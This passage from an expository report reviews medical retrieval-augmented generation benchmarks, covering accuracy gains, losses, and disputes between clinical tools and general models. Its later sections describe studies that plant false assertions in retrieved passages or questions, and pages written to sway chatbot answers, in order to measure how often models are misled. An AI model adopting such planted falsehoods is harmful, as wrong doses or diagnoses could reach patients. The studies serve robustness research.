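The passage on children's doses comes first by a small margin because both searches ranked it highly. Another model, the reranker, then processes the question together with each of the top 20 passages and scores how well they match. The system keeps the five passages with the highest scores. Reranking is slower than comparing precomputed vectors, so the system does it only for those 20.

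The program places those five passages in the context with the question and the instructions. They are the d in P(a | q, d; θ). The model still writes one token at a time from the same parameters, but a passage containing "1.5–2.0 mL/kg" makes those numbers much more probable. The model must pick the right passage and multiply by 15 on its own. It can cite the passage so the doctor can open it, though the citation may not support the whole claim.

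Each step can fail. In Vollmer and colleagues' test, the top five search results included 92% of the reference passages needed to answer the questions. When the search misses the right passage, the model has to answer from memory or from text about something else.

### A fixed library, the open web, or the model's own choice

Whoever sets up a retrieval system must choose which sources it searches. With a fixed library, a hospital knows exactly which documents the model can be given, but it must replace outdated ones when guidelines change. A live web search can find a guideline published yesterday, but it can also return blogs and advertisements.

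Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, measured how much the choice of websites affects a chatbot's answers. They asked three versions of Perplexity, a web search chatbot, 130 questions based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines. Each version answered every question four times searching the whole web and four times searching only the Academy's site and journals. Neurologists who didn't know which setting had been used graded the answers.

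| System | Correct, open web | Correct, Academy sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

OpenEvidence, which searches its own index of medical literature, got 82.5% right. Restricting searches to professional societies' sites helped the weakest version of Perplexity most. For that version, answers that cited at least one non-professional source had half the odds of a better grade. But the questions came from guidelines that those sites publish, and a doctor who doesn't know which society has written about a problem can't narrow the search as well. Every system in the test could search, so the figures show the value of better sources rather than of retrieval itself.

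A single search may not be enough for a diagnosis, because results based only on the description of the patient may cover one possible disease and leave out the others. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* describes a system that breaks a question into possible diagnoses, looks up evidence on the radiology reference site Radiopaedia, and reasons over the results in several rounds. The paper reports that the system consistently improved diagnostic accuracy when compared with ordinary online retrieval and no retrieval in 25 models.

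Many chatbots let the model decide whether to search. This saves time on easy questions, but the decision depends on how well the model detects gaps in its knowledge. A model that confidently gives 50, the Task Force's old starting age for mammograms, may never search for the current one.

### The gain of 18% and where it came from

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known figure for medical retrieval, a gain in accuracy of "up to 18%", in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They combined 7,663 multiple-choice questions from five existing sets into a test, MIRAGE, and built a toolkit, MedRAG, to answer them. MedRAG's library held about 54 million passages from research abstracts, textbooks, the clinical reference StatPearls and Wikipedia. It searched using only the question, not the answer options, and gave the model 32 passages. The model wrote out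 its reasoning before answering, both with and without the passages.

The 18% is a relative gain. GPT-3.5's average score rose 10.9 percentage points, from 60.7% to 71.6%, the largest increase among the six models. The medical model PMC-LLaMA gained the least, at 0.5 points. The table shows where the two OpenAI models' gains came from.

| Question set | Questions | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with documents | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with documents |
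|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med (exams) | 1,089 | 89.4% | 87.2% | 72.9% | 75.5% |
| MedQA-US (exams) | 1,273 | 84.0% | 82.8% | 65.0% | 66.6% |
| MedMCQA (exams) | 4,183 | 69.9% | 66.7% | 55.3% | 58.0% |
| PubMedQA* (research) | 500 | 39.6% | 70.6% | 36.0% | 67.4% |
| BioASQ-Y/N (research) | 618 | 84.3% | 92.6% | 74.3% | 90.3% |
| Average of the five sets | | 73.4% | 80.0% | 60.7% | 71.6% |

With retrieval, GPT-4 scored lower on all three exam sets, although only the drop on MedMCQA is clearly larger than chance. Its overall gain came entirely from the two sets about research findings, especially PubMedQA*. Each PubMedQA* question is about the finding of a particular study, and the possible answers are "yes", "no" and "maybe". The original version supplies the study's abstract, but Xiong and colleagues removed it, so without retrieval the model had to remember the finding or guess. Retrieval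 usually restored the abstract, which was the first search result for 79.6% of these questions.

MIRAGE's average also gives each question set equal weight, regardless of size. If every question counts equally, GPT-4's gain shrinks from 6.5 points to about 0.4, and GPT-3.5's from 10.9 to about 5.5. MIRAGE is therefore good evidence that retrieval helps a model find a specific published result, but weak evidence that it helps a strong model answer exam questions.

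### Small gains and some losses

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested retrieval with five open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of questions, some from patients and some from exams. They combined four search methods with four libraries: PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, and two collections of online answers, Yahoo Answers and HealthCareMagic. Each model answered with either five retrieved passages or none. They conclude that retrieval usually improves scores by no more than one or two points.

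Retrieval lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions more often than it raised it. The table shows average accuracy on three exam sets, with the range across the four libraries.

| Model | No documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 77.3% to 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4% | 82.3% to 86.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.7% | 68.6% to 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3% | 79.7% to 81.4% |
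| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.6% | 84.0% to 84.9% |

In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and library, the model did worse with documents than without, and Mistral 7B lost up to 7 points. The scores without documents look high, though. Llama 3.1 8B got 83.8% on MedQA here, compared with about 68% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test. Different prompts might explain the difference, but if something raised only the scores without documents, the real losses from retrieval are smaller than they appear.

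The free-text results need even more caution because the main metric, ROUGE-L, measures word overlap rather than medical accuracy. It finds the longest series of words that an answer and a reference share in the same order, and calculates what proportion of each text that series makes up. Suppose the reference for a 15 kg patient is "Give 22.5 to 30 mL". The wrong answer "Give 5 to 10 mL" shares three of five words ("give", "to" and "mL") and scores 0.60. The correct answer "Between 1.5 and 2 mL per kilogram" shares only "mL" and scores 0.17.

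Llama 3.1 8B had the largest average gain on this measure, from 13.1 to 14.2 out of 100 with PubMed as the library. This gain may or may not reflect a real medical improvement. The model's score rose much more on one question set, BioASQ, from 21.7 to 27.4. BioASQ's questions are based on PubMed articles, so the library contained the evidence for answering them.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle is that models make poor use of the text a search retrieves. They chose 100 PubMedQA questions for which another model judged that every search method had retrieved enough information to answer. With keyword search, Llama 3.1 70B's score on these questions rose from 41% to 66% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 41% to 58%, while Qwen2.5 72B's fell from 38% to 35%. Their explanation fits the Qwen result better than the Llama results, and they acknowledge that they didn't directly measure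 whether the models used the passages. Adding unrelated documents pushed most scores below those without retrieval.

Other tests are more favourable. *MRAG* (2026), a set of English and Chinese tasks, reports that retrieval made models more reliable on every task and helped larger models more, though it made long answers somewhat less readable. Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025), in *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash questions from the Swedish doctors' exam. Its score rose from 52.2% to 65.6% with retrieval. They call this an initial experiment, and the starting score was oddly low for that model. The test rejects answers in the wrong format, so the retrieved documents may have improved the model's formatting as well as its medical accuracy.

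Some reported gains combine the effects of retrieval and other changes. Hassan, Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Medical Question-Answering Systems*, highlight a rise from 55.4% to 71.8% on PubMedQA for the old model Llama 2. Fine-tuning accounts for 8.9 points and retrieval for 7.5. Two medical professionals checked answers to a sample of 100 questions and found that factual errors fell from 35% with fine-tuning alone to 14% with retrieval added. Because the fine-tuning examples all included relevant passages, the model may have been at a disadvantage when answering without them.

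### Questions drawn from a guideline

Retrieval tends to help more when the questions come from a single guideline that the model can search. Vollmer and colleagues wrote 50 questions from the German guideline on mouth cancer and tested five models with and without their retrieval system. GPT-5 had its tools switched off when it answered without the guideline. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the answers against the guideline, without labels showing the condition. It rated accuracy from 1 to 5 and recorded a hallucination if an answer contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or made up specifics.

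| Model | Hallucinations, no documents | Hallucinations, with guideline | Change in accuracy (1 to 5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | +0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | +0.72 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | +0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | +0.30 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | +0.36 (not significant) |

With the guideline, the average hallucination rate fell from 42% to 4%, and on 25 further questions it fell from 32% to 1%. Answers with the guideline were also shorter, at 264 words instead of 484, which left fewer chances for error, but the drop remained large after the researchers adjusted for length. When they gave DeepSeek the correct section directly, without a search, it made no recorded hallucinations and scored 4.96 out of 5.

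Three specialists in oral surgery also graded the answers. The researchers deleted all citations to hide whether the model had used the guideline, but the specialists still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. Their ratings could therefore reflect what they expected of retrieval. Claude's grades agreed closely with theirs, but this doesn't rule out bias, because Claude may have picked up the same signs that the guideline had been used.

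The reference answers came from the same 2021 guideline that the models could search, so this is a fair test of looking up the guideline, but not of whether its advice is still correct.

Wada and colleagues' study of contrast media is relevant to hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own computers. They wrote 100 artificial cases, and a radiologist found hallucinations, meaning clinically dangerous misinformation, in 8% of Llama 3.2 11B's answers without retrieval and in none with it. With 100 cases, the true rate with retrieval could be as high as about 3%. Three commercial models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, also produced no hallucinations on the same cases, without retrieval. On average, the radiologist ranked all three above Llama with retrieval, though GPT-4o mini was only slightly ahead.

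Retrieval did not help in a test about endocarditis, a dangerous heart infection that dental work can cause. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025) asked models 28 true-or-false questions about preventive antibiotics, with and without passages from the American Heart Association's 2021 guideline. GPT-4o scored 78.6% both ways, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower with the passages.

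Neither drop was statistically significant, and one question is worth 3.6 points on a test this small. When the prompt began "You are an experienced dentist", Gemini did slightly better with retrieval than without. The scores without documents also came from an earlier study, so the models may have changed in between. Mourão and Juliasse (2026) point out in *Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* that such results depend on the combination of prompt, search settings and model, which researchers need to report in full.

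The scoring may also have played a part. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 42.1% with the guideline, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The researchers counted uncertain answers and refusals as wrong, so a model that gave an uncertain answer because the passages didn't settle the question would have lost points. Retrieval may have fixed one problem from the earlier study, in which GPT-4o still cited the 2007 version of the guideline. With retrieval, all the models identified the 2021 version as current.

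### Why the results differ

A simple calculation accounts for much of the disagreement. Let r be the chance that the search finds a passage with the answer, u the chance that the model answers correctly with such a passage, and v the chance that it answers correctly when the passages don't contain the answer. Then:

accuracy with retrieval = r × u + (1 − r) × v

Retrieval helps if this is greater than m, the model's accuracy from memory. The table uses invented numbers for two typical cases.

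| | From memory (m) | r | u | v | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare fact that the library states outright | 30% | 92% | 95% | 25% | 89% |
| Exam case, strong model | 90% | 50% | 93% | 86% | 90% |

Accuracy with retrieval is almost the same in both rows, but retrieval adds 59 points for the rare fact and nothing for the exam case. In both rows, v is a little below m because irrelevant passages can cause a model to miss a question it would have answered correctly from memory.

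The type of question affects r and u. A dose or a recommendation usually appears in one passage, whereas an exam case may require the model to combine several findings that no passage discusses together. In Masanneck and colleagues' test, Perplexity's odds of a better grade were about two to four times as high on factual questions as on patient cases, while OpenEvidence showed no clear difference.

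The model's existing knowledge determines m, and therefore how much retrieval can improve its answers. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues suggest that large models had already learned the well-known endocarditis guideline in training. Similarly, the weaker models gained the most accuracy in Vollmer and colleagues' test. This seems to conflict with *MRAG*, where larger models gained more, but a larger model may use a passage better and also need it less. Which effect is larger depends on how obscure the questions are.

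The choice of documents to search can matter more than the search method. When Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only textbooks, its score on the BioASQ research questions fell from 74.3% to 60.7%, and its average over all five sets fell below its score from memory. With PubMed alone, the average rose to 69.7%. The number of passages also matters. On exam questions, retrieving eight or fewer tended to lower GPT-3.5's score, which may partly explain the losses that Nourbakhsh and colleagues found with five.

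Finally, the choice of measure can hide a gain from retrieval or make one appear. GPT-5's accuracy rating hardly changed when it was given the mouth cancer guideline, but its hallucination rate fell from 28% to 4%. The hallucination rate also depends heavily on who reviews the answers. In an earlier round, human reviewers recorded hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers without the guideline, while Claude later recorded 36%.

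### The dispute over clinical tools

Doctors can use general chatbots or products built for medicine, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which comes from the publisher of a widely used medical reference work. Two 2026 studies compared such products with general models and reached opposite conclusions.

In June, Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* in which general models outperformed specialized medical tools. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the researchers put questions from MedQA and HealthBench to UpToDate Expert AI, OpenEvidence and three general models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). Three AI models judged the answers. Peer reviewers objected that general models may have trained on these public questions, so the researchers added 100 questions based on real questions from physicians.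 Three physicians from a panel of 12 graded each answer without knowing which system had written it.

The general models led on all three tests. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives these scores for the two public ones:

| System | Licensing exam questions | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Best general model | 97.4% (Gemini) | 88.0% (GPT) |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% |
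| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% |

Both companies objected to the paper. OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract it because the test questions were public and because of what the company called a massive undisclosed conflict of interest. It says the researchers had asked for access to its system to power their own competing product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. UpToDate criticised the small sample, which outsiders can't reproduce, and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for right answers. Oermann told Spichak that the team stands by its results and had disclosed the relevant interests as the journal and institution require.

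*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors preferred OpenEvidence's answers more often than those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The study used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. For each question, a doctor in the same specialty saw two unlabelled answers and chose the better one on each of five criteria, or rated them equal. The table shows wins minus losses, as a percentage of all comparisons.

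| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

When doctors compared answers from OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5, they preferred OpenEvidence for accuracy in 45.0% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated the two equal in the remaining 40.3%. Length also influenced them, since every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was longer. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons.

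This study has a conflict of interest too. OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians who took part, though the researchers don't work for the company. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half had OpenEvidence accounts. Those without one also preferred its answers, but by a smaller margin.

Feng and colleagues point out that the NYU team took its doctors' questions from a hospital version of ChatGPT, while theirs came from OpenEvidence. Each kind of product therefore won on questions from its own users, who may bring it the questions it handles best. That can't be the whole explanation, because the studies' results also differ on HealthBench. OpenEvidence trailed far behind on that benchmark when AI judges graded the answers, but led by 14.1 points on accuracy when Feng and colleagues' physicians compared answers to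 187 HealthBench questions. The use of AI judges probably explains part of this difference. When Feng and colleagues had the general models grade the same pairs as the physicians, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The physicians' grades are the better evidence in both studies.

Neither study shows that models answer better from memory than with retrieval. Feng and colleagues switched web search on for all three general models, so they compared one way of searching with another. Spichak doesn't say whether the general models in the NYU study could search. Even if they couldn't, they differ from the clinical tools in underlying model, instructions and library, and any of these differences could explain the result. A direct test would ask one model the same doctors' questions with search on and with search off.

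## When retrieved documents make answers worse

The average gain from retrieval is the share of answers that documents correct minus the share that they spoil. A gain of one percentage point could mean that retrieval corrected 20 answers in a thousand and spoiled 10, or corrected 140 and spoiled 130. The second system is much riskier, because it gives wrong answers to 130 people whom the model alone would have answered correctly.

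### Comparing answers one by one

To separate the answers that documents correct from those they make wrong, researchers ask a model each question twice, once from memory and once with documents. Each question then falls into one of four groups: right both times, wrong both times, right only with documents, or right only from memory.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with and without added text, though the text was added to the questions instead of retrieved. The study put 10,932 medical questions to 11 configurations of current models. In one version of the test, every answer option came with a sentence supporting it, true for the right option and false for the others. Average accuracy fell only from 71.1% to 70.5%, but 18.7% of the answers that had been right became wrong. For 1,000 questions, these averages imply that roughly 133 answers changed from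 right to wrong and 127 from wrong to right.

| | Right with the added sentences | Wrong with the added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Right without them (711) | 578 kept right | 133 turned wrong |
| Wrong without them (289) | 127 corrected | 162 still wrong |

The sentences changed the result for about 260 questions, though the net effect was only a fall from 711 to 705.

Let a be the share of questions that a model gets right from memory, h the share of those answers that documents turn wrong, and c the share of wrong answers that they correct. Then:

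change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × h

A strong model already answers most questions correctly, so retrieved documents can spoil many more answers than they can correct. If a is 0.912, accuracy rises only if c is more than ten times h. Documents that spoil 5% of the right answers must correct over half of the wrong ones to keep accuracy from falling.

Even comparing individual answers doesn't always show why they changed. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) compared a maternal-health assistant's answers with retrieval on and off, and linked four worse answers to the retrieved passages. In seven other pairs, some aspect of the answer got a lower rating, but the records didn't show that retrieval was responsible. Irrelevant passages were sometimes harmless. In a case about convulsions, the search returned a passage on diabetes, and the model didn't use it.

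### RAG-Stress

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model replaces a correct answer with a single false statement from a supplied passage. They tested fifteen systems, from GPT-5.6 to open models with 7 billion parameters. They kept live search off and chose the passages in advance.

Each system first answered from memory. The researchers then took a passage that supported the right answer and made a copy with one assertion changed to support a particular wrong answer. In their invented example, an institute founded in Northbridge becomes one founded in Southbridge. For exam questions, the planted answer was one of the wrong options. The researchers also varied whether the assertion came near the beginning, middle or end of the passage.

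The systems answered under two instructions. Under the strict one, the model had to treat the documents as the main source of truth and answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". Under the soft one, it could use the documents when helpful but had to prefer its own knowledge if they conflicted with well-known facts. The main measure, the misleading rate, covers only the questions the model had answered correctly from memory. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave the planted answer after receiving the documents.

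The medical part used 1,000 English questions from MedQA and 1,000 from its Chinese counterpart, all with answer options. The table shows the English results for five of the systems.

| Model | Right from memory | Right with sound passages, strict | Right with sound passages, soft | Misled, strict | Misled, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 912 | 968 | 958 | 21.4% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 905 | 962 | 887 | 18.7% | 8.2% |
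| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 889 | 863 | 842 | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 612 | 863 | 831 | 38.4% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 583 | 766 | 789 | 41.7% | 24.3% |

GPT-5.6 therefore abandoned about 195 of its 912 right answers under the strict instruction and about 89 under the soft one. All fifteen systems had higher misleading rates under the strict instruction, in both languages. Four small models trained to work with search engines did worst, adopting the planted answer on average 49.9% of the time under the strict instruction and 40.1% under the soft one. Their training may have made them rely on search results, but they differ from the other models in too many ways to be sure.

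Badly made edits don't explain these results. Annotators checked 200 of the edited English medical passages, and 88% passed on all four criteria, which included fluency and whether the text supported the planted answer. Excluding the passages that failed slightly widened the gap between the two instructions. On a set of trivia questions, false assertions near the end of the passage misled the fifteen systems more often than those in the middle (37.0% compared with 30.3% under the strict instruction).

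The strict instruction did little to improve answers, even when the passages were sound. On the English medical questions, it raised the seven largest systems' average accuracy with sound passages from 89.6% under the soft instruction to 91.4%, but it also raised their misleading rate from 11.1% to 24.0%. In a separate check on 500 trivia questions, the strict instruction raised Llama 3 8B's rate of adopting planted answers from 50.5% to 64.5%. With sound passages, the model corrected 70.4% of its wrong answers under the strict instruction and 72.4% under the soft one, a difference that could be due to chance.

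### The point at which retrieval stops paying

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many misleading passages a system can tolerate. Let m be the share of questions for which the passages mislead. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.6 gets 968 of 1,000 questions right with sound passages. With misleading ones it gets 912 − 195 = 717. Its expected score is:

(1 − m) × 968 + m × 717

If retrieval returns misleading passages for a share m of questions, the model's score with retrieval equals the 912 it scores from memory when m = (968 − 912) / (968 − 717) = 56/251, or about 22%. Above that share, the model does better without retrieval.

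Under the soft instruction, the two scores are 958 and 823, and the break-even point rises to 34%. The strict instruction gives the higher score only if retrieval returns misleading passages for fewer than about 9% of questions.

| Model | Break-even, strict | Break-even, soft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 22% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25% | None |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | None | None |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 62% |
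| Llama 3 8B | 43% | 59% |

"None" means that the model scored lower with only sound passages than it did from memory. The small models were misled far more often, but retrieval can include more bad passages and still help them, because good passages raise their scores so much.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues warn against combining their two measures into a net benefit, because one covers all the questions and the other covers only those the model answered correctly from memory. The estimate combines them by assuming that GPT-5.6, given a misleading passage, would still miss all 88 questions it got wrong from memory. If it got some of them right, the break-even point would be higher. The estimate also assumes that the model gives up a right answer only for the planted one, and that every passage either supports the right answer or misleads. Real searches also return useless passages, and models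 make other errors, both of which would lower the break-even point. The estimate also counts all errors equally, although a wrong dose matters more than a wrong date.

Harmful documents lowered other models' scores much more than helpful ones raised them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested three smaller models on health questions with helpful or harmful documents. On neutrally worded questions, Phi-4 scored 95.3% without documents, 93.3% with helpful ones and 63.7% with harmful ones. Llama 3 8B scored 90.8%, 91.2% and 57.9%. The scores without documents have wide margins of error, but not wide enough to explain losses of over 30 points.

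### Chatbots that link to stem-cell clinics

*RAG-Stress* planted its errors, so it doesn't show how often ordinary searches return misleading pages. Businesses that sell treatments have a reason to publish such pages. According to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), researchers in one study asked six chatbots about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, with questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" They ran the questions from five cities. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, of which 23.4% led to for-profit businesses selling treatments and only 3.7% to governments and other public institutions.

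For-profit providers made up 53% of the links from Meta's Llama, 28% from Gemini, 24% from ChatGPT, 8% from DeepSeek, 4% from Claude and 0.8% from Grok. Jeremy Snyder, who led the study, said that many of the stem-cell businesses made unsupported claims about treating these conditions.

The study counted links rather than wrong answers, and a chatbot could link to a clinic while warning against its treatment. The 23.4% therefore can't be compared with the 22% break-even point. It is unclear from Simon Fraser University's account whether the chatbots had web search on, but at least some seem to have. Of the for-profit links, 17.3% led to clinics offering a behavioural therapy for autism that the researchers hadn't asked about. The researchers believe these clinics had written pages about stem cells only to appear in search results. If so, a business can influence a chatbot's medical answers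 by writing pages for search engines.

### False statements in the question or the patient's notes

Misleading text can also reach a model without any search. A doctor may record a mistaken diagnosis, and colleagues may copy it from note to note until it reads like established history.

The main version of *MedMisBench* adds one false sentence supporting a wrong option to each question. This lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0% and made 51.5% of previously right answers wrong. The effect depended heavily on the sentence's apparent source. Sentences attributed to a guideline, discharge note or similar authority overturned 69.5% of right answers, plain statements 65.2%, and claims attributed to the patient only 18.5%. Models are thus most easily misled by text that resembles medical search results.

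A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 responses to questions that contained a false sentence. In 34 of them (38%), the model had accepted the false claim and given a wrong answer that could cause serious harm. Most of the reviewed responses were wrong, so this percentage doesn't apply to all answers.

Longer reasoning did not reliably protect models against false sentences. A false sentence overturned 39.6% of GPT-5.4's right answers when the model answered without reasoning first, and 36.1% when it reasoned before answering. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 61.7% to 65.0% when the model reasoned more.

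A false claim can mislead a model even without supporting evidence. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) used 8,627 questions from *MedMisBench* to compare invented evidence for a wrong option with a bare assertion that the option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the invented evidence and 49% after the bare assertion. Two open models showed the same pattern.

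The answers often gave no sign of this influence. On a subset of 1,153 questions, GPT-5.4 did not mention the bare assertion in 87% of its responses, and in 61% of those it had chosen the option the assertion supported. A doctor reading only the response would have no reason to suspect that a stray line in the notes had determined the answer.

### Errors made with a sound passage in view

A model can also make errors when the document is accurate. In the first experiment of *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026), Llama 70B received passages from medical textbooks and wrote questions and answers based on them. Medically trained annotators, who could see the passages, found hallucinations in 1,090 of the 5,543 question-and-answer pairs (19.7%). They still gave 98.8% of the pairs the highest rating for relevance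 to general practice.

The model wrote the questions as well as the answers, so some of the faults counted in that 19.7% may be in the questions. The definition is also broad and includes irrelevant content and failure to follow the instructions. The figure doesn't measure closed-book errors or how often a model misreads a passage when answering a user. But the result shows that a relevant, well-written text can be wrong even when its source is in the context, much as legal research tools cited real cases that didn't support their answers.

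In the second experiment, several models answered the finished questions, and hallucination rates ranged from 27.1% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 9.3% for one with 70 billion. The paper calls this test "zero-shot", which normally means the models saw no worked examples. The paper doesn't specify whether they saw the passages, so it is unclear whether these rates measure closed-book or grounded answering.

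### When memory and the document disagree

Suppose a model answers, without retrieval, that the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends starting mammograms at age 50, and a search returns the current recommendation, which gives 40. The model should follow the document. If the model instead answers 40 and the search returns the 2016 recommendation, which gives 50, it should keep its original answer, or at least take the document's date into account. The table shows how three approaches handle both cases.

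| Approach | Memory outdated, document current | Memory current, document outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the document | Right | Wrong |
| Weigh the two | Right, unless the model is too sure of the old age | Right if the model recognises that the document is old |
| Train a model with little factual memory | Right | Wrong, unless the model questions the date and finds a newer document |

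The strict instruction in *RAG-Stress* is a form of the first approach. It makes most sense for a library that a hospital maintains itself, because staff can trace a wrong answer to a document and correct that document for everyone. But the instruction offers no protection if nobody notices the error.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) argue for the second approach in *ClashEval*. They tested six models, all now old, on 1,294 questions, including 249 about drug doses from the clinical reference UpToDate. Each question came with a document containing the answer, in its original form or altered. They altered doses by multiplying the correct figure by a factor from 0.1 to 10.

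One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the reference gave as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory and 30 mg when it saw the genuine document. When the figure in the document was changed to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, but when the figure was changed to 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. Models were generally less likely to adopt a figure the further it was from the correct one. They can therefore catch a misplaced decimal point more easily than a 50% error in the dose.

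The models also followed documents more often when they had given their own answer a low probability. The table shows what two of the models did when only the document or only their own answer was right. The rows don't add up to 100% because the models sometimes gave a third answer.

| Model | Only memory right: kept it | Only memory right: followed the document | Only document right: followed it | Only document right: kept memory |
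|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% | 4.1% |

Claude Opus relied on incorrect documents about half as often as GPT-4o and on correct ones just as often, so a model can evidently rely less on incorrect documents without using correct ones less.

Whether weighing the document beats always following it depends on how often the document is right when it and the model disagree. If it is right half the time, always following it scores 50%, while Claude Opus scores 74.3%. More generally, if x is the share of disagreements in which the document is right, always following it scores x, and Claude Opus scores 0.901x + 0.585(1 − x). The two scores are equal when x is about 86%. For GPT-4o, the figure is 77%. If a hospital's library is right in 95% of disagreements, a model that always followed it and read it without error would do better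 than either of these models.

Weighing retrieved documents against the model's own knowledge works worst when that knowledge is outdated and the model relies on its own confidence. A model trained on thousands of texts that give the old screening age may have very high confidence in it, and so give too little weight to the one document with the new age. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that this is uncommon when the new guideline is in the context. In such cases, a document's date is a better guide than the model's confidence, but the model can use the date only if the retrieval system supplies it.

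Cohen and colleagues take the third approach by training small models on text with the names replaced by placeholders. With passages retrieved from Wikipedia, their model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 44.9% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 35.7% for an otherwise identical model trained on ordinary text. On TriviaQA, the figures were 63.4% and 52.8%. The placeholder model, which had memorized little, also abstained more often, on 19% of Natural Questions compared with 11% for the ordinary model. In a fact-checking test, it still scored higher than the ordinary model when the search failed to find the right passage, 62.7 to 54.3.

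These results support the approach when evidence is missing, but the tests didn't include deliberately false documents. A model that remembers no doses has nothing to check a wrong dose against. To reject 300 mg of olanzapine, a model needs the same memory that produces outdated answers. A model without that memory would also be of little use when the search system is down. None of the tests was medical, and all the models were very small by current standards.

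### Searching less, checking more and withholding claims

If a bad document can spoil a right answer, one remedy is to search only when the model is unsure. The GPT-5.6 figures give a rough idea of how sure it should be. Let p be the chance that its answer from memory is right. Searching under the strict instruction is worthwhile when:

p < 0.968 × (1 − m) / (1 − 0.786 × m)

In the formula, 0.968 is the model's accuracy with sound passages, and 0.786 is the share of its right answers that it keeps after seeing a misleading passage. If 10% of searches return misleading passages, the model should search whenever p is below about 95%, and if 30% do, the threshold falls only to 89%. A model should therefore skip the search only when it is almost certain, which requires reliable confidence estimates. The formula assumes that sound passages help equally with easy and hard questions, so the true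 threshold for hard questions is probably lower.

Cohen and colleagues also let their models decide whether to search, though without a set confidence threshold. The ordinary model searched on 41% of the questions in Natural Questions and got 38.2% of all the questions right, slightly more than the 35.7% it got when every question came with passages. But 21.5% of its answers had no support. The model with little memory searched on 56% of the questions, got 44.9% right and gave unsupported answers 13.2% of the time. The ordinary model probably searched too little, since it got most questions wrong but searched on fewer than half.

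Another remedy is to check an answer against several sources before giving it. Zhou, Zou and colleagues tested a similar method on the hardest part of *MedMisBench*. The system planned a search, opened web pages, checked whether they supported its answer and cited them. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of right answers that a false sentence overturned fell from 81.5% to 16.1%. With the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it was still 40.7%. The check helped because it brought in outside evidence. If the system had compared its draft only with the passage that misled it, it would have approved the error, since the two agree.

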